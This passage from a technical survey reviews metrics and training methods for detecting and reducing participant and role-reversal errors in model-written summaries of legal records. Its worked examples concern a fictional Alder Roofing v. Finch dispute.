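support(*s*, *r*) = Σ *wᵢ* · sim(*sᵢ*, *rᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the entries for role *i*, sim is their similarity from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that role. Both sums cover only the roles that the summary event fills, so leaving out a date costs nothing. SRLScore takes the best-supporting source event for each of the summary's *n* events and averages the results:

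SRLScore = (1/*n*) Σₛ maxᵣ support(*s*, *r*)

This metric would score the Alder summary too high. With equal weights and exact matching, "Finch sued Alder" gets one third of a point against Alder's real claim, because only the verb matches. But it gets two thirds against Finch's counterclaim, because both parties match. SRLScore keeps the higher figure, so the summary scores (4 + 2/3)/5 ≈ 0.93. None of the seven roles is specifically for the sum or the reason, which tie the sentence to the unpaid invoices.

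Partial credit also hides substitutions. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a summary changed the cricketer Chris Tremlett's first name to James. Human raters scored it 0, but SRLScore gave it 0.87. That score is consistent with one of the metric's similarity options, which measures the share of the summary's words that match the source. Three of the five words in "Former England seamer James Tremlett" appear in the source's description of him, and the verb and patient match fully, so the score would be (0.6 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.87.

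The opposite mistake occurred when a summary said an executive would "resign" where the source had "step down". People scored the summary 1, but SRLScore gave it 0.10. Fan and colleagues suggest that a metric might agree better with people if a single mistake could sharply lower the score. That seems right for participant errors, since a summary that names the wrong defendant shouldn't get two-thirds credit for the event.

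SRLScore's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.43 across three sets of news summaries, compared with 0.15 for ROUGE-1. Its correlations did not differ significantly from those of the other specialized metrics Fan and colleagues tested.

They also tried coreference resolution, which adds a copy of each event for every combination of names and descriptions. If Alder has two descriptions and Finch has three, one event becomes six. This raised the average correlation only to 0.45 and increased processing time from 2.35 to 19.32 seconds per summary. Fan and colleagues considered the run time impractical for longer texts, and a court record can be far longer than a news article.

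For legal records, accuracy matters more than speed. If the software wrongly links "the respondent" to Alder, one of the extra copies may exactly match a reversed event. SRLScore keeps the best match, so that one wrong link would give the reversal full marks.

### Word links and meaning graphs

A dependency arc is a grammatical link between two words, such as the one between "sued" and its subject. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, trained a model, known as DAE, to judge whether the source supports each arc in a generated sentence. The sentence's score is the average over its arcs:

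*F*(*h*, *x*) = (1/|*d*(*h*)|) Σ *Fₐ*(*a*, *x*)

In this formula, *x* is the source, *h* is the generated sentence, *d*(*h*) is its set of arcs, and *Fₐ* is the model's score for arc *a*. Goyal and Durrett define a sentence as unfaithful if even one arc is unsupported, but they averaged the arc scores because scoring each sentence by its worst arc proved very unstable. If a reversal breaks 2 arcs in a sentence of 20, the sentence still scores 0.9 even when the model judges every arc correctly.

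DAE can show which words caused a low score, but a lawsuit with claims in both directions is a hard case for it. In "Finch sued Alder for $48,000 in unpaid invoices", Finch's counterclaim might support both the link between "Finch" and "sued" and the link between "sued" and "Alder", even though the sentence is wrong to connect her claim to the invoices. Goyal and Durrett found a related problem in their automatically labelled training data, where most arcs wrongly marked as supported were exact matches in the wrong context.

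Meaning graphs keep those links together. An abstract meaning representation (AMR) turns a sentence into a graph of concepts joined by labelled relations. In principle, "Alder sued Finch" and "Finch was sued by Alder" produce the same graph.

Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *FactGraph*, used these graphs in four steps:

1. Select the five source sentences most similar to the summary sentence.
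2. Convert those sentences and the summary sentence into graphs.
3. Encode the graphs, and separately encode the text of the summary and source.
4. Combine the results and classify the summary sentence as factual or not.

Their opening example resembles a legal status error. A news article reported that Donald Trump had considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, but a summary said that Trump would fire Mueller. The summary's graph lacks the concept "consider". Similarly, if a summary turns "Alder alleged that Finch owed $48,000" into "Finch owed $48,000", its graph lacks "allege".

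The full system reached a balanced accuracy of 87.6% on a mixed set of news summaries, compared with 83.9% for a strong text classifier, but only 69.9% on the BBC summaries alone. In a separate test of its parts, adding the graphs to the text raised the score from 88.4% to 91.2%, while the graphs alone scored 77.7%. Ribeiro and colleagues note that AMR leaves out details such as verb tense. This can matter in law, where "will pay" and "paid" describe different stages of a case.

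Measuring only the overlap between two graphs worked poorly. Its correlation with human judgments was at most 0.13, the same as ROUGE-L's, on a test portion of FRANK, the collection of news summaries with labelled errors. Selecting only five source sentences is also risky for a court record, because the search may return the counterclaim and miss the original claim.

### Metrics that ask questions

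If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a metric called QAGS on this idea. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, then tested each part of the process and combined the best ones:

1. Select noun phrases from the summary as answers.
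2. Have a model write a question for each answer, and discard any question that the summary itself can't answer.
3. Have a second model answer the questions from the source.
4. Score how well each pair of answers agrees, giving 0 if the source contains no answer.

In their example, the source reports that the Knicks beat the Rockets, but the summary has them beating the Bucks. The question "Who did the Knicks beat?" has a different answer in each text, so the metric detects the error. It should detect some party substitutions in the same way. For the summary sentence "The State charged Leo Grant with forging invoices", one question would be "Whom did the State charge with forging invoices?" The answer in the summary is Leo Grant, and the answer in the record is Paul Reyes.

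A reversal is harder to detect. The sentence "Mara Finch sued Alder Roofing for $48,000 in unpaid invoices" produces the question "Who sued Alder Roofing for $48,000 in unpaid invoices?" Nobody did, so the correct result is "no answer". But a model may answer "Mara Finch" because she did bring a claim against Alder, and the reversal will then go undetected.

Fabbri and colleagues describe this weakness, in which the same name appears in both the summary and the source, but in different contexts. Their metric's balanced accuracy on validation data was 77.5%. It fell to 72.1% when they removed the zero score for unanswerable questions, and to 67.4% when they also stopped discarding bad questions.

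They also found that asking only about named entities reduced accuracy to 66.4%, probably because the summaries averaged only three such names. The best question-writing model produced longer questions than the others, averaging about 17 words compared with 10, and stayed closer to the summary's wording. In a lawsuit, a longer question is more likely to include the sum or date that identifies the claim.

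One untested way to catch reversals is to ask about an event without naming either party. For example, the answer to "Who sued over the $48,000 in unpaid invoices?" is Alder in the record but Finch in the summary. Software could write such questions from a checked event table.

A newer metric, *PlainQAFact* (2025), did best among the automatic metrics in one test on biomedical summaries, in which software had replaced terms with others from a medical vocabulary. Those replacements are more like inserting an outside party than reversing the roles of two parties.

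### Which metrics detected errors within an event

FRANK's semantic frame errors are the closest published category to participant errors, although they also include wrong verbs, dates and places. To find out which metrics detect them, Pagnoni and colleagues left out one category of errors at a time and recalculated each metric's correlation with human judgments. If the correlation fell, the metric had been detecting that category.

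The correlations in the table come from later papers that used FRANK's test portion. A perfect metric would score 1.

| Metric | Method | Overall correlation | Semantic frame errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Word overlap | 0.13 | Negative contribution in 2021 |
| DAE | Support for each arc | 0.17 | Good in 2021, poor in a 2022 test |
| FactCC | Classifier trained on artificial errors | 0.20 | Best in 2021 |
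| QAGS | Questions and answers | 0.22 | Its strongest category in 2021 |
| FactGraph | Text and meaning graphs | 0.35 | Strong in 2022 |
| FactKB | Classifier trained on facts about entities | 0.47 | Best in 2023 |

These results depend on the setup. On the full FRANK collection, QAGS had a correlation of only 0.06. The conflicting results for DAE come from Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022). In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, they used a later version of the metric and reversed the labels for each error category instead of leaving them out. They attribute DAE's poor result to scoring each arc separately.

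Feng, Balachandran and colleagues (2023) developed *FactKB* specifically to improve the detection of semantic frame errors. They trained a model to fill in missing names and relations in facts from a knowledge base, then trained it on human-labelled summaries. In one of their examples, a news story reports that an elephant threw a stone that struck a girl, and earlier metrics missed a summary's mistake about who was hit. FactKB gives one verdict for the whole summary and does not locate the error, so it can't count participant errors.

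These metrics are now mainly of historical interest, because FRANK's summaries are dated and researchers increasingly use general-purpose language models as judges. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) describes a judge that weighs arguments for and against each sentence and returns a verdict, an error type, the relevant source sentences and a reason. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) describes judges trained on summaries with deliberately inserted errors, including wrong verbs and entities.

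The output format matters as much as the choice of judge. The strict test in *Averaging Bias* gives each sentence only a 0 or a 1, which is enough to compute an overall faithfulness score but not to count reversals.

A good metric should also ignore changes in wording that leave the meaning intact. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* found that such changes shifted the scores of all six metrics to some degree, though MiniCheck's moved very little. A team can test both properties on its own cases by taking correct summaries, swapping the parties in one copy of each, and rewriting another copy in the passive voice. The score should fall for the swapped copy and stay the same for the passive one.

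### ARC: coverage of legal arguments

The metrics above check the contents of a summary for errors, so a summary can pass all of them and still omit the court's main reason. *ARC* (Argument Representation Coverage; Elaraby and Litman, 2025) measures that kind of omission.

They used 1,049 Canadian cases in which annotators had labelled sentences by their role in the argument: the issue (a legal question in the case), the reasons for the decision, or the conclusion (the ruling). Such sentences make up only 7.66% of the opinions but 66.51% of the human-written summaries. ARC works as follows:

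1. Take the labelled sentences that a good summary should cover. Elaraby and Litman call these the salient arguments.
2. Have GPT-4o split each one into small facts.
3. Remove any fact that the original sentence does not entail.
4. Have a model compare each remaining fact with the summary and label it "supported", "missing" or "not-factual". The last label means that the summary contradicts or misrepresents the fact.
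5. Average the results, first within each argument and then across all of them.

The third step, the entailment check, can prevent a participant error. One sentence reported that a father had applied to have the mother cited for contempt "for denial of access". GPT-4o turned part of this into "The father applied for denial of access". The check removed that statement, which presented the mother's alleged wrong as the father's request.

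Let *Fᵣ* be the set of facts from argument *r*, and let δ(*f*, *S*) be 1 if summary *S* correctly covers fact *f* and 0 otherwise. The score for one argument is:

ARC_role(*r*, *S*) = (1/|*Fᵣ*|) Σ δ(*f*, *S*)

If *R* is the set of salient arguments, the score for the summary is:

ARC_score(*S*) = (1/|*R*|) Σ ARC_role(*r*, *S*)

### How ARC compares with experts

Two legal experts had rated 90 summaries for coverage on a four-point scale. Elaraby and Litman removed three on which the experts differed by more than a point. They then compared the average ratings for the other 87 with each metric's scores using Kendall's tau, which is the share of summary pairs that the metric and the experts rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

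| Metric | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| ARC, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as judge | 0.509 |
| ARC, with GPT-4o as judge | 0.465 |
| FactScore, with GPT-4o | 0.405 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.391 |
| BERTScore | 0.354 |

The differences are modest. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.465 means agreement on about 73% of pairs, and 0.391 means about 70%. With 87 summaries, the standard error of each tau is roughly 0.07, so the order of the metrics is uncertain. The experts also rated coverage, which shared words can partly capture, so ROUGE-1's respectable result here does not mean it is better at detecting reversals.

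FactScore normally measures precision by splitting a generated text into small facts and calculating the share that a trusted source supports. For this comparison, Elaraby and Litman instead checked the salient arguments against the generated summary, so their result reflects FactScore's performance as a coverage metric. Used normally, with the court record as the trusted source, FactScore would count the reversed claim in the five-event summary as unsupported and give the summary 4 out of 5.

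### What ARC found in legal summaries

Elaraby and Litman scored summaries from eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models' average scores on the legal cases ranged from 0.45 to 0.73, depending on the model, the judge and the set of cases. The human-written summaries scored about 0.98. The salient sentences appear to come from those same summaries, so the 0.98 is better treated as a check on the metric than as a measure of human skill.

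The models lost most of their points by omitting facts. They left out 28% to 56% of the facts and got 2% to 6% wrong. A model can't misstate a fact it leaves out, so the error rate among the facts it mentions is more informative. With GPT-4o as judge, that rate was about 3% for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-14B, and nearly 11% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. These figures cover wrong facts of every kind, including dates and amounts. All eight models are far behind the best systems of late 2026.

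The models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, and drew more on the beginning and end of an opinion than on the middle. Such a summary may correctly report who won but leave out who brought the claim, so a reader might guess the roles. Asking the models to focus on key arguments did not reliably help. With GPT-4o as judge, it raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 0.676 to 0.703 but lowered the scores of both LLaMA models.

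### Whether ARC would catch a reversal

Suppose the salient arguments in Alder's civil case contain five facts, and a model writes this summary:

> Mara Finch sued Alder Roofing for $48,000 in unpaid invoices. The court found Alder's work negligent and ordered it to pay her $30,000.

| Argument | Fact | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Alder claimed $48,000 from Finch for unpaid invoices | Not-factual |
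| Issue | Finch claimed against Alder for negligent work | Missing |
| Reason | Alder's work was negligent | Supported |
| Conclusion | The court dismissed Alder's claim | Missing |
| Conclusion | The court ordered Alder to pay Finch $30,000 | Supported |

The issue scores 0, the reason 1 and the conclusion 0.5, so the summary's ARC score is 0.5. The next table shows the expected results when only the summary's first sentence changes. The last column gives the count that ARC lacks.

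| First sentence | ARC score | "Not-factual" labels | Participant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mara Finch sued Alder Roofing for $48,000 in unpaid invoices." | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| "Alder Roofing sued Mara Finch for $84,000 in unpaid invoices." | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alder Roofing sued Mara Finch for $48,000 in unpaid invoices." | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| The correct sentence, plus "The State charged Simon Vale with forging invoices." | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

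ARC gives the same score to a reversal, a wrong amount and an omission. The "not-factual" label separates the first two from the omission but not from each other. ARC also misses Simon Vale, because it checks only whether facts from the record appear in the summary, not what else the summary contains. For the same reason, it would miss a reversed third-party claim that was not among the salient arguments.

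Judges also apply the label loosely. In an example from a scientific article, GPT-4o labelled a fact "not-factual" because the summary left out a comparison with earlier work, though "missing" would have been a better label. Counting "not-factual" labels is therefore a poor way to count participant errors, even when the record contains every relevant fact.

### Adding a count of participant errors

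ARC needs two additions, neither of which anyone has tested. The first is an extra instruction for the judge:

> If the label is "not-factual", add a second label. Write "participant" if the summary gives someone the wrong role in this event, the wrong legal standing or someone else's statement. Otherwise write "other". Name the person or organization in the record and the one in the summary.

The second is a pass from the summary back to the record. The judge takes each claim about a person or organization, looks for the event in the record and labels any mistake as one of the five working kinds of error or "other participant error". This pass would catch the Simon Vale error. If both passes find the same mistake, the team should count it once.

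The team can then report two figures alongside the ARC score:

participant error rate = claims with a participant error / all claims about a person or organization

affected summaries = summaries with at least one participant error / all summaries

Both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of summaries with at least one wrong claim are necessary because errors can cluster. If 100 summaries have five claims each and 100 of the 500 claims are wrong, the claim error rate is 20% whether the errors affect all 100 summaries or only 20.

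Before relying on the new count, the team should compare it with the work of two human annotators on a sample of its own cases.

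## Training models to keep participants straight

Unlike retrieval, prompting and checking, fine-tuning (further training) changes the model that writes the summary. It requires access to an open model or a provider's training service, so it mostly suits organizations that summarize many similar files.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on documents paired with reference summaries, raising the probability of each word in the reference. The model never sees a false summary, so nothing teaches it that a false statement such as "Finch sued Alder" is worse than an awkward sentence. Researchers have tried to fix this by adding false summaries to the training data, marking the input or scoring the output. Most report only overall faithfulness, and their models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

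### Contrastive training

Contrastive training gives a model correct and false summaries of the same document and pushes their internal representations apart. For the Alder record, one training example could contain these sentences:

| Label | Summary |
|---|---|
| Correct | "Alder Roofing sued Mara Finch for $48,000 in unpaid invoices." |
| Correct paraphrase | "Mara Finch was sued by Alder Roofing for $48,000 in unpaid invoices." |
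| False | "Mara Finch sued Alder Roofing for $48,000 in unpaid invoices." |

Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, applied this idea to news. The model turns each summary into a vector, *h*, and sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors. For a correct summary *i* and its paraphrase *j*, the loss is:

loss(*i*, *j*) = −log [exp(sim(*hᵢ*, *hⱼ*)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*hᵢ*, *hₖ*)/τ)]

The sum covers every summary in the example except *i*. The temperature τ, which Cao and Wang set to 1, controls how strongly differences in similarity count. They add this loss to the ordinary one, so the model still learns to write the reference.

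If the first sentence has a similarity of 0.90 to the paraphrase and 0.95 to the reversal, the loss is 0.72. Training that moves those values to 0.95 and 0.20 lowers the loss to 0.39. The starting values are invented, but they follow the pattern that Denning and colleagues found.

*CLIFF* would not have produced this false sentence, however, because its name-swapping rule replaces one name at a time with another of the same type from the article. It could change "Mara Finch" to "Paul Reyes", which is a party substitution, but it could not swap a person's name with a company's.

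When a lawsuit includes a counterclaim, swapping the parties' names can produce another true sentence. A team building training data from lawsuits should therefore keep the sum claimed or the reason for the claim in each sentence, and check every supposedly false version against the event table.

Three judges compared *CLIFF*'s summaries with those from ordinary fine-tuning, using 100 articles from each of two news collections. On BBC articles, they rated the version of *CLIFF* with the best training data more factual in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the figures were 20.0% and 2.3%. The false summaries used to train that version came from the model's own low-confidence output, not from swapped names. Cao and Wang counted intrinsic and extrinsic errors but not participant errors.

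### Fewer wrong references in short chats

*CONFIT*, the conversation study whose "wrong reference" category includes reversed speakers, comes closer to measuring participant errors. Tang and colleagues built false summaries by swapping nouns within a reference summary, which can completely reverse the participants' roles. They also trained the model to predict whether two words in a conversation came from the same speaker.

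Annotators who did not know which model had written each summary then checked 100 chats and 20 meetings. The table shows the share of summaries with a wrong reference.

| Model | Chats, ordinary training | Chats, *CONFIT* | Meetings, ordinary training | Meetings, *CONFIT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 37% | 17% | 35% | 30% |
| Pegasus | 25% | 18% | 35% | 30% |
| T5 | 46% | 13% | 50% | 50% |

In the chats, the drops for BART and T5 are too large to attribute to chance, but the drop for Pegasus is not. The chat results are the best available evidence that training can reduce participant errors. In the meetings, the fall from 35% to 30% is a difference of one summary out of 20.

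The meetings are a better guide to court transcripts than the chats because they had four speakers and averaged 289 turns, while the chats usually had two speakers and averaged about 11 turns. The category also covers errors other than role reversal. Tang and colleagues credit the speaker task for the improvement, but their counts cover only the full method, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the speaker task and how much from the swapped nouns.

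### Training the choice of each name

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FRSUM*, trained models on the moment when they choose a name. Take the reference "The State charged Paul Reyes with forging invoices." After the words "The State charged", the method compares the probability of "Paul Reyes" with the probabilities of other names and numbers in the source, such as "Leo Grant". At each step in writing the name, the penalty is:

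penalty = max(0, log *p*(wrong name) − log *p*(right name) + γ)

The penalty disappears only when the right name's score exceeds the wrong name's by at least the margin γ. Of the possible wrong names, training uses the one with the largest penalty. It also slightly distorts the model's encoding of the document in the direction that makes mistakes more likely, so the model learns to handle harder cases.

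Two annotators sorted the errors in 100 summaries from each news collection into types based on FRANK. All four systems in the table use T5, and the figures are the annotators' average counts. "Candidate selection" is the method described earlier, which replaces names in a summary and picks the best version.

| System | Entity errors, BBC | Predicate errors, BBC | Entity errors, CNN and *Daily Mail* | Predicate errors, CNN and *Daily Mail* |
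|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.5 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| *CLIFF* | 21.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| Candidate selection | 20.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| *FRSUM* | 20.3 | 14.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

*FRSUM* more than halved entity errors on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, but the counts are so small that even a drop from 13 to 6 could be chance. On BBC articles, the three special methods performed about equally well, and *FRSUM* barely changed the errors that came from outside the article (35.0 to 35.5). This is expected, because the wrong names it uses all come from the source. It is therefore unlikely to stop a model from inventing a defendant such as Simon Vale.

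Another gap is reversals, where a summary swaps who sued whom. *FRSUM* trains each name after the correct preceding words, for example "Alder Roofing" after "Mara Finch was sued by". A model that writes "Mara Finch sued" instead has already made the mistake before it reaches the second name. Wu and colleagues trained only on names and numbers, and left errors in relations to future work.

### A trained corrector

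Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, left the summarizing model alone and trained a second model, FactEdit, to repair its output:

1. Software masks the subject, object or relation in a correct summary.
2. A model proposes ways to fill the gap. The researchers use its 5th- to 15th-ranked suggestions, which they expect to be plausible but false. They checked 500 by hand, and over 90% were false.
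3. FactEdit learns to turn each false summary back into the original. About one example in five is already correct, so that it also learns when to change nothing.

Masking the relation can produce a role reversal in one step, because "Alder Roofing ___ Mara Finch" accepts both "sued" and "was sued by".

FactEdit raised the share of summaries rated factual by about 8 percentage points on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and 13 on BBC articles, among summaries with semantic frame errors, the FRANK level that includes wrong participants. These ratings come from a later version of DAE, an automatic metric. Studies disagree about how well DAE detects these errors, so the true gains could be smaller or larger.

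In the human evaluation, two annotators read 20 corrected summaries and rated FactEdit's factuality at 3.33 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for an earlier corrector. They did not rate the uncorrected summaries, so the ratings can't show whether FactEdit was better than no correction.

A corrector can also damage a good summary. On output from a system that mostly copied its source, FactEdit lowered the share of summaries judged factual from 93.1% to 90.3%. Balachandran and colleagues warn that it often rewrites correct summaries and may add new errors. FactEdit also relies on the source passages that share the most words with the summary, and those passages may concern a different claim. In legal work, it would be safer to run a corrector only on claims that another check has flagged and then compare its changes with the record.

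### Learning from real mistakes

Artificial swaps may not resemble the errors that models make on their own. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, therefore collected real ones. Four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarized news and chats, and GPT-4o marked the words that the source did not support. The most effective of three training methods, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of each marked word *x*:

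loss(*x*) = −log(1 − *p*(*x*))

Cao and Wang found unlikelihood training less reliable than contrastive training, but their version penalized every word of a false summary. In the false summary "Mara Finch sued Alder Roofing for $48,000 in unpaid invoices", most of the words are correct, including the sum and the reason. Penalizing only the marked words avoids teaching the model to leave those details out.

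One of the paper's examples is a role reversal. Robert offers to collect some balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address. With unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that Robert asked for it. Huang and colleagues measured only overall faithfulness, using automatic metrics, so their results don't show how often the method fixes role reversals.

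The method also depends on GPT-4o detecting the mistake. A summary with no marked words becomes a positive example, so a missed reversal would train the model to make more reversals.

### Marking argument roles in court decisions

In *ArgLegalSumm*, Elaraby and Litman (2022) used 1,049 real Canadian court decisions, which they later used again for ARC. They placed markers around each sentence that stated an issue, a reason or a conclusion, then fine-tuned models on the marked text. In the Alder judgment, a pair of conclusion markers would enclose "The court dismisses the plaintiff's claim."

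The table gives ROUGE scores out of 100 on 104 test cases for Longformer, a model that can read long documents.

| Input | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | 49.6 | 22.8 | 46.5 |
| Roles labelled by people | 50.5 | 26.3 | 47.9 |
| Roles predicted by software | 50.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 |

Labels predicted by software worked almost as well as human labels, although the software's average F1 was only 63.4%. BART did not improve, perhaps because its input holds too little of a long decision to include most of the markers.

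ROUGE can't detect a role reversal, and Elaraby and Litman did not measure faithfulness or participant errors. The markers show what each sentence does in the reasoning, which might reduce speaker errors by helping a model separate the court's ruling from a party's argument. They don't identify the parties, so they would not help it tell Alder from Finch. Summaries from marked input were also about a third shorter, so a fair comparison would have to count errors per claim.

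A follow-up paper, *Towards Argument-Aware Abstractive Summarization of Long Legal Opinions with Summary Reranking* (Elaraby, Zhong and Litman, 2023), generated several summaries of each case and kept the one whose words overlapped most, by ROUGE-1, with the sentences predicted to carry the argument. The ROUGE-1 score rose to 54.1, from 49.0 for the earlier marked-input model. But ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so this selection method could not screen out summaries that swapped the parties' roles. Again, no experts checked the results.

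### Preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of summaries, one preferred (*y*⁺) and one rejected (*y*⁻):

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))])

Here π is a summary's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the model favors the preferred summary over the rejected one more than it did at first. A correct summary and a copy with the participants' roles swapped would make a natural training pair.

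*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) similarly used a language model to replace names and other facts in correct summaries with false ones. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.73 for faithfulness when the rejected summaries had no inserted errors, 0.71 when they had only altered facts, and 0.77 when they also had an unsupported addition in one sentence. At 7 billion parameters, DPO and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 0.96, barely above the untrained model's 0.95. These overall scores could hide a change in errors about names.

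Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had models write pairs of summaries with nearly the same wording. One automatic metric scored the summaries by the similarity of sentence vectors and another by entailment. The researchers kept a pair for training only when both metrics scored the same summary higher, which removed 27–37% of pairs. ChatGPT sorted the errors that remained in the trained models' summaries by type. Noun and predicate errors, which are close to participant errors, had mostly fallen, but no person checked the counts.

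The gains were again smaller in stronger models. On BBC articles, an automatic factuality score rose by 24.7 points for BART, 2.6 for Llama 3.2 and 0.7 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Training on one metric alone sometimes lowered the score.

The similarity metric detects role reversals poorly. The method records which summary scored higher but not by how much, so a tiny lead for the reversed sentence counts as much as a large one. If the entailment metric scores the other summary higher, the filter removes the pair from the training data.

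### Why a reward must detect swaps

In reinforcement learning, a model writes summaries, receives a score (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to write the high-scoring ones. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let *c* be a correct summary, *s* the same summary with two parties swapped, and *R* the reward. If training reaches its ideal result:

π(*c*)/π(*s*) = (π₀(*c*)/π₀(*s*)) × exp((*R*(*c*) − *R*(*s*))/β)

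β is the strength of the penalty. If both summaries get the same reward, the last term is 1 and the ratio does not change, so a model that wrote nine correct versions for every reversal will still do so. If the correct version's reward were 0.2 higher and β were 0.1, the ratio would rise from 9 to about 66.

A reward that scores a reversal the same as a correct summary doesn't train a model to avoid reversals, though in practice training may change their number as a side effect. ROUGE-1 is worse because it can score a reversal above a correct passive sentence, which would train the model toward the reversal. A team should run the party-swap test from the previous section on any reward before using it.

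Rewarding only the final answer has a similar weakness. A reward for naming the winner would accept "Finch sued Alder for unpaid invoices and won" even if Alder was the one who sued. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that outcome-only rewards made unfaithful reasoning worse in small models, even when their answers were correct. Its method and that of *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead reward individual reasoning steps that are supported. Both papers report improvements in overall faithfulness or hallucination, but not in participant errors.

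Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to legal text. *ReGal* (2025) uses PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for predicting and summarizing Indian court judgments. Rewards that account for people's roles are still rare. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) calls preference signals that combine roles, factuality and narrative structure "underexplored" for conversations with several participants.

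### Copying and leaving parties out

A model can also get a high faithfulness score without getting better at identifying who played which role. It can copy wording from the record. For example, "The respondent asks this court to leave it in place" is fully supported by the Alder record but doesn't tell the reader who the respondent is. The model can also write less, and avoid naming the wrong person by leaving names out.

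Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, tackled the second problem in summaries of hospital stays. A model wrote eight summaries from each set of patient records, and a checker labelled their claims as supported, contradicted or not addressed. Leaving out penalties for repetition and boilerplate, each summary's score was:

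score = supported − 3 × contradicted − 0.5 × not addressed + 0.25 × total claims (counting at most 12)

Applied to three possible summaries of the Alder record, the formula gives:

| Summary | Contradicted claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five correct claims | 0% | 6.25 |
| One correct but vague claim: "A court resolved a dispute over a roof." | 0% | 1.25 |
| Four correct claims and one role reversal | 20% | 2.25 |

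This score can separate the first two summaries, which an error rate alone can't do, but it also ranks the summary with a reversal above the vague one. The method's other filters would discard that pair, but a team using only the score would need a heavier penalty for accusing the wrong person.

DPO on the selected pairs cut contradicted claims from 10.7% to 1.9%, according to the checker that had chosen the pairs. The drop was smaller, from 11.6% to 6.4%, when measured with GPT-4o, which had no part in the training. In 100 blind comparisons, two researchers rated the trained model more faithful 56 times and the original 18 times. On records from 1,000 other patients, the rate measured with GPT-4o fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%. These results don't separate participant errors from other mistakes.

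Liu and colleagues also tested the method after removing its controls on coverage and repetition. Without them, the preferred summaries in the training pairs had an average of 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones, and the resulting models produced summaries with more repetition and fewer supported claims.

Only about 29% of the checker's high-confidence contradiction flags were right, but the two summaries in a pair differed by more than four flagged claims on average, so single mistakes mattered less. A pair that differs only in who sued whom depends on one label and would need a much better checker. For court records, that label could come from the event table. Training could also use the table to reward summaries that name both parties to each main event, which would discourage vague summaries. Nobody appears to have tested either idea.

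### Comparison of methods

| Method | Date | Domain | Measured effect on participant errors | Tested on legal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training, Cao and Wang | 2021 | News | Entity errors per 100 summaries fell from 24.5 to 21 and from 13 to 10 in a later study | No |
| Contrastive training with a speaker task, Tang and colleagues | 2021 | Chats and meetings | Wrong references fell by 7 to 33 percentage points in chats and by 0 to 5 in meetings | No |
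| Training the choice of names, Wu and colleagues | 2022 | News | Entity errors per 100 summaries fell from 24.5 to 20.3 and from 13 to 6 | No |
| Trained corrector, Balachandran and colleagues | 2022 | News | About 8 and 13 points more summaries with semantic frame errors judged factual, by an automatic metric | No |
| Argument-role markers, Elaraby and Litman | 2022 | Court decisions | Not measured | Yes, Canadian cases |
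| Choosing summaries by argument content, Elaraby and colleagues | 2023 | Court decisions | Not measured | Yes, Canadian cases |
| Penalties on wrong words, Huang and colleagues | 2025 | News and chats | Not measured; one published example of a corrected reversal | No |
| DPO with altered facts, Lakara and colleagues | 2026 | General summaries | Not measured | No |
| DPO with two metrics, Ye and colleagues | 2026 | News and Reddit posts | Noun and predicate errors mostly fell, according to ChatGPT | No |
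| DPO with a claim checker, Liu and colleagues | 2026 | Hospital records | Not measured | No |
| Rewards for supported reasoning steps, Gui and colleagues | 2026 | Multi-step reasoning | Not measured | No |
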